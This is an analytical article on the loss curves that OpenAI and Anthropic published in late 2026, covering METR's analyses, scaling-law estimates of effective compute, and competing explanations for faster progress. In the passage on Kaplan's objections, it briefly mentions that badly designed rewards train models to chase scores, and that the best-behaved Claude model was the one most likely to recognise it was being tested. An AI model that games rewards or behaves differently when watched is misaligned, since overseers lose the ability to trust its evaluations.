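At its launch in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. A price cut on July 30 made it 25x cheaper than GPT-5.5. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the two models on 23 benchmarks. Luna scored higher on 9 and GPT-5.5 on the other 14. On a test of recalling details from long documents, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. The price therefore fell 25x in about three months for customers whose work resembles the nine tests where Luna scored higher, but customers who need to search long documents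 still have to pay for the larger GPT-5.5.

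## What do the loss curves published in late 2026 show?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This was a much stronger claim than his February estimate that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20%.

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published soon afterwards support the first half of the claim. Pretraining improved faster in 2026, clearly at OpenAI and less clearly at Anthropic. The curves show little about the cause, and outsiders lack the numbers needed to calculate growth in effective compute from them.

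### The two curves

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted AI companies to compare their models by pretraining loss and to use it in setting shared safety limits. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

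Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the figures for 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio of four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

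The ratio is so high partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. On this measure, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The values below come from a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

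| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

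From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November model, it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. This comparison probably overstates the speedup, because the later figure relies on models that Anthropic had not yet released, while the earlier one uses only released models. The best released model, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237.

The two companies tested their models on different text, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. Techkoll reported that METR's researchers thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's. They suggested that this was partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

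### Converting loss into effective compute

A scaling law can turn a fall in loss into a gain in effective compute. A simple version is:

L = E + kC^(−a)

C is training compute, E is again the loss that no training can remove, and the constants k and a describe one set of training methods. Solving for compute gives C = (k/(L − E))^(1/a). Suppose a model built with the old methods has loss L₁ and a newer model has loss L₂. To match the newer model, the old methods would need more compute by this factor:

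gain = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/a)

The constant k cancels, but the gain depends heavily on E and a. Outsiders don't know either of them for OpenAI's code, so the values of E and a used here are invented. If a is 0.15 and the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the gain is (0.91/0.76)^6.67, or 3.3x, when E is 0, and (0.41/0.26)^6.67, or 21x, when E is 0.5. The gain is larger in the second case because the same fall removes 37% of the avoidable loss instead of 16%. Halving a squares the gain, which would turn 21x into about 430x.

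The yearly rates are just as uncertain. A fall in loss of 0.156 in a year, starting from 0.90, means effective compute grows 3.6x if E is 0 and 27x if E is 0.5. Outside estimates imply growth of 14x a year, which lies between the two, so OpenAI's curve is not enough to confirm or refute them.

Even if E and a were known, the result would combine the effects of larger training runs and better methods. A 21x gain could come from 7x more compute and 3x better efficiency, or from 2x more compute and 10.5x better efficiency. Telling these apart requires knowing each model's training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. On such a plot, models from a company that only scaled up would fall along a single curve, and better methods would put points below it. Cotra and Denain also discussed what further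 data would help interpret the break.

机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. He said these included models that had advanced the frontier. If training compute had grown 5x a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have reached 10²⁶ in March 2024 and almost 4 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026. Most of these models are therefore far below that trend, and better methods and data must explain much of Anthropic's progress. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had come to dominate the growth in capabilities. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

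McCandlish's figure covers single training runs. Kaplan added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text written by models). Some of the apparent saving may therefore be compute that Anthropic used before the final run began, much as the training compute reported for a distilled model leaves out what was used to train the larger model.

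### Loss and capability

A company measures pretraining loss before reinforcement learning starts, so the loss leaves out what a model gains from that stage. Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models shows how large that gain can be. The scores below are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
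|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Pachocki had proposed that companies stop at agreed limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

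Kaplan had two other objections to such a limit. Developers could make their measured loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how quickly a model's parameters adjust near the end of training. Customers would not notice, because they pay for the finished model. A limit on pretraining could also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can train models to chase scores. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behavior in Anthropic's automated tests. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. Both objections are to using loss as a safety limit and do not make the published curves less accurate.

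OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a change in trend at that time. In a December 5 note summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers proposed an explanation: benchmarks reward models both for predicting text well and for making good use of extra output tokens, for instance to reason for longer. They suggest that OpenAI's reasoning models improved mostly at using extra tokens during 2024 and 2025, so their scores rose while loss hardly moved.

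That account fits o1 and o3 well. It explains 2026 only if gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time pretraining sped up, so that the total kept rising at a steady rate. This is possible but would be quite a coincidence. METR described the note as unfinished work that had received less review than its reports.

### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster?

Part of the break could be a measurement artefact. GPT-4o came with a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, twice the old one, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If it cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement that isn't visible in the raw numbers. Correcting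 for this would add roughly 0.015 a year to the earlier decline and reduce the speed-up from about 7x to 4x, so loss would still have fallen much faster in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase considered an artefact possible but unlikely. A small test set makes each score noisier, but every model is tested on the same code, so some of the noise cancels when the models are compared.

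A more serious concern is that the training data may have changed. Patel and Han refused to compare their small models by loss on a fixed text because the models had learned from different data. OpenAI's curve is based on that kind of comparison. If OpenAI added more code to its training data, loss on code would fall faster than the models improved in general. Raschka named the choice of how much code to include as one likely source of pretraining gains. But Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, so the break is unlikely to be only an artefact.

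A backlog of delayed work could explain most of it. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalled OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that a model code-named Spud brought two years of research to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break. Gw also considered it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before Spud. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used its spare computing power for a few larger runs. Gw estimated that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large run of three to four months.

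The size of the fall is compatible with a two-year backlog. Two ordinary years at 14x a year would raise effective compute about 200x, much more than the 21x in the worked example. But with the smaller value of *a*, the fall would require 430x, more than a two-year backlog would provide. The flat curve before 2026 also supports the backlog explanation, which gw called the null hypothesis to beat without claiming it was certainly true.

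If gw is right, the rate should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The rate had not clearly dropped by November, when an unreleased OpenAI model reached a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. METR left the unreleased model out of its fit.

A single unusually large training run would have a similar effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered this explanation for an earlier jump in the capabilities of Anthropic's models. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that the model was about five times larger. Such a run produces gains that would otherwise have come later, and the company cannot keep increasing its compute at that rate. McCandlish's figure doesn't rule out this explanation, since a run can be five times larger than the last one and still use less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

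Amodei attributes the jump to AI-assisted research. This explanation would matter most for the future, because better models would keep making research faster. Todd considered it but doubted that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of pretraining advances, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he did not think AI had already caused one in 2026. AI may have contributed to the break in OpenAI's curve, but the backlog better explains most of it, because it accounts for both the timing and the flat years before.

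### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest outside evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic comes from an 11-week assessment that METR published on November 5. METR found that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier pace, though results varied across its analyses. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The public version omits most of the key evidence, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached that conclusion.

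In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's capability chart in several ways to see how much the trend lines shaped the impression it gave. METR had argued that a single jump was not the whole explanation. Dprkay found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63x the earlier rate, fit the data quite well. That fit still shows a real acceleration, but a smaller one. Dprkay expected Anthropic's internal use of Mythos to speed up progress somewhat, but only after a fairly long delay.

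Tadepalli, another critic, replied that much of the speed-up comes from growth in research compute, which is the compute a company uses for experiments rather than for training its final models. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can run many more experiments without making its largest training run any bigger. Kaplan's remark about the importance of compute for research supports Tadepalli's explanation. The two causes are hard to separate, because AI that writes code quickly lets researchers use more chips.

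The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suspected that Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025 because large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning had reached Anthropic later than it reached OpenAI. Progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but almost all of that speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI-assisted research had added a second acceleration on top of the first, progress at the frontier should be about four times as fast as the original trend. Nostalgebraist instead saw each company speed up once, by a similar amount.

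Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) supports the first part of this argument. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. A separate trend for reasoning models fit the data best, with a one-off jump followed by improvement two to three times as fast. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

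Nostalgebraist's explanation works better for capability scores than for loss. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and cannot directly lower a base model's loss, yet Anthropic's loss fell about twice as fast after April 2026 as before. Better reasoning models could have contributed indirectly, by writing synthetic training data or helping with research. Such help with research would be a modest version of what Amodei described.
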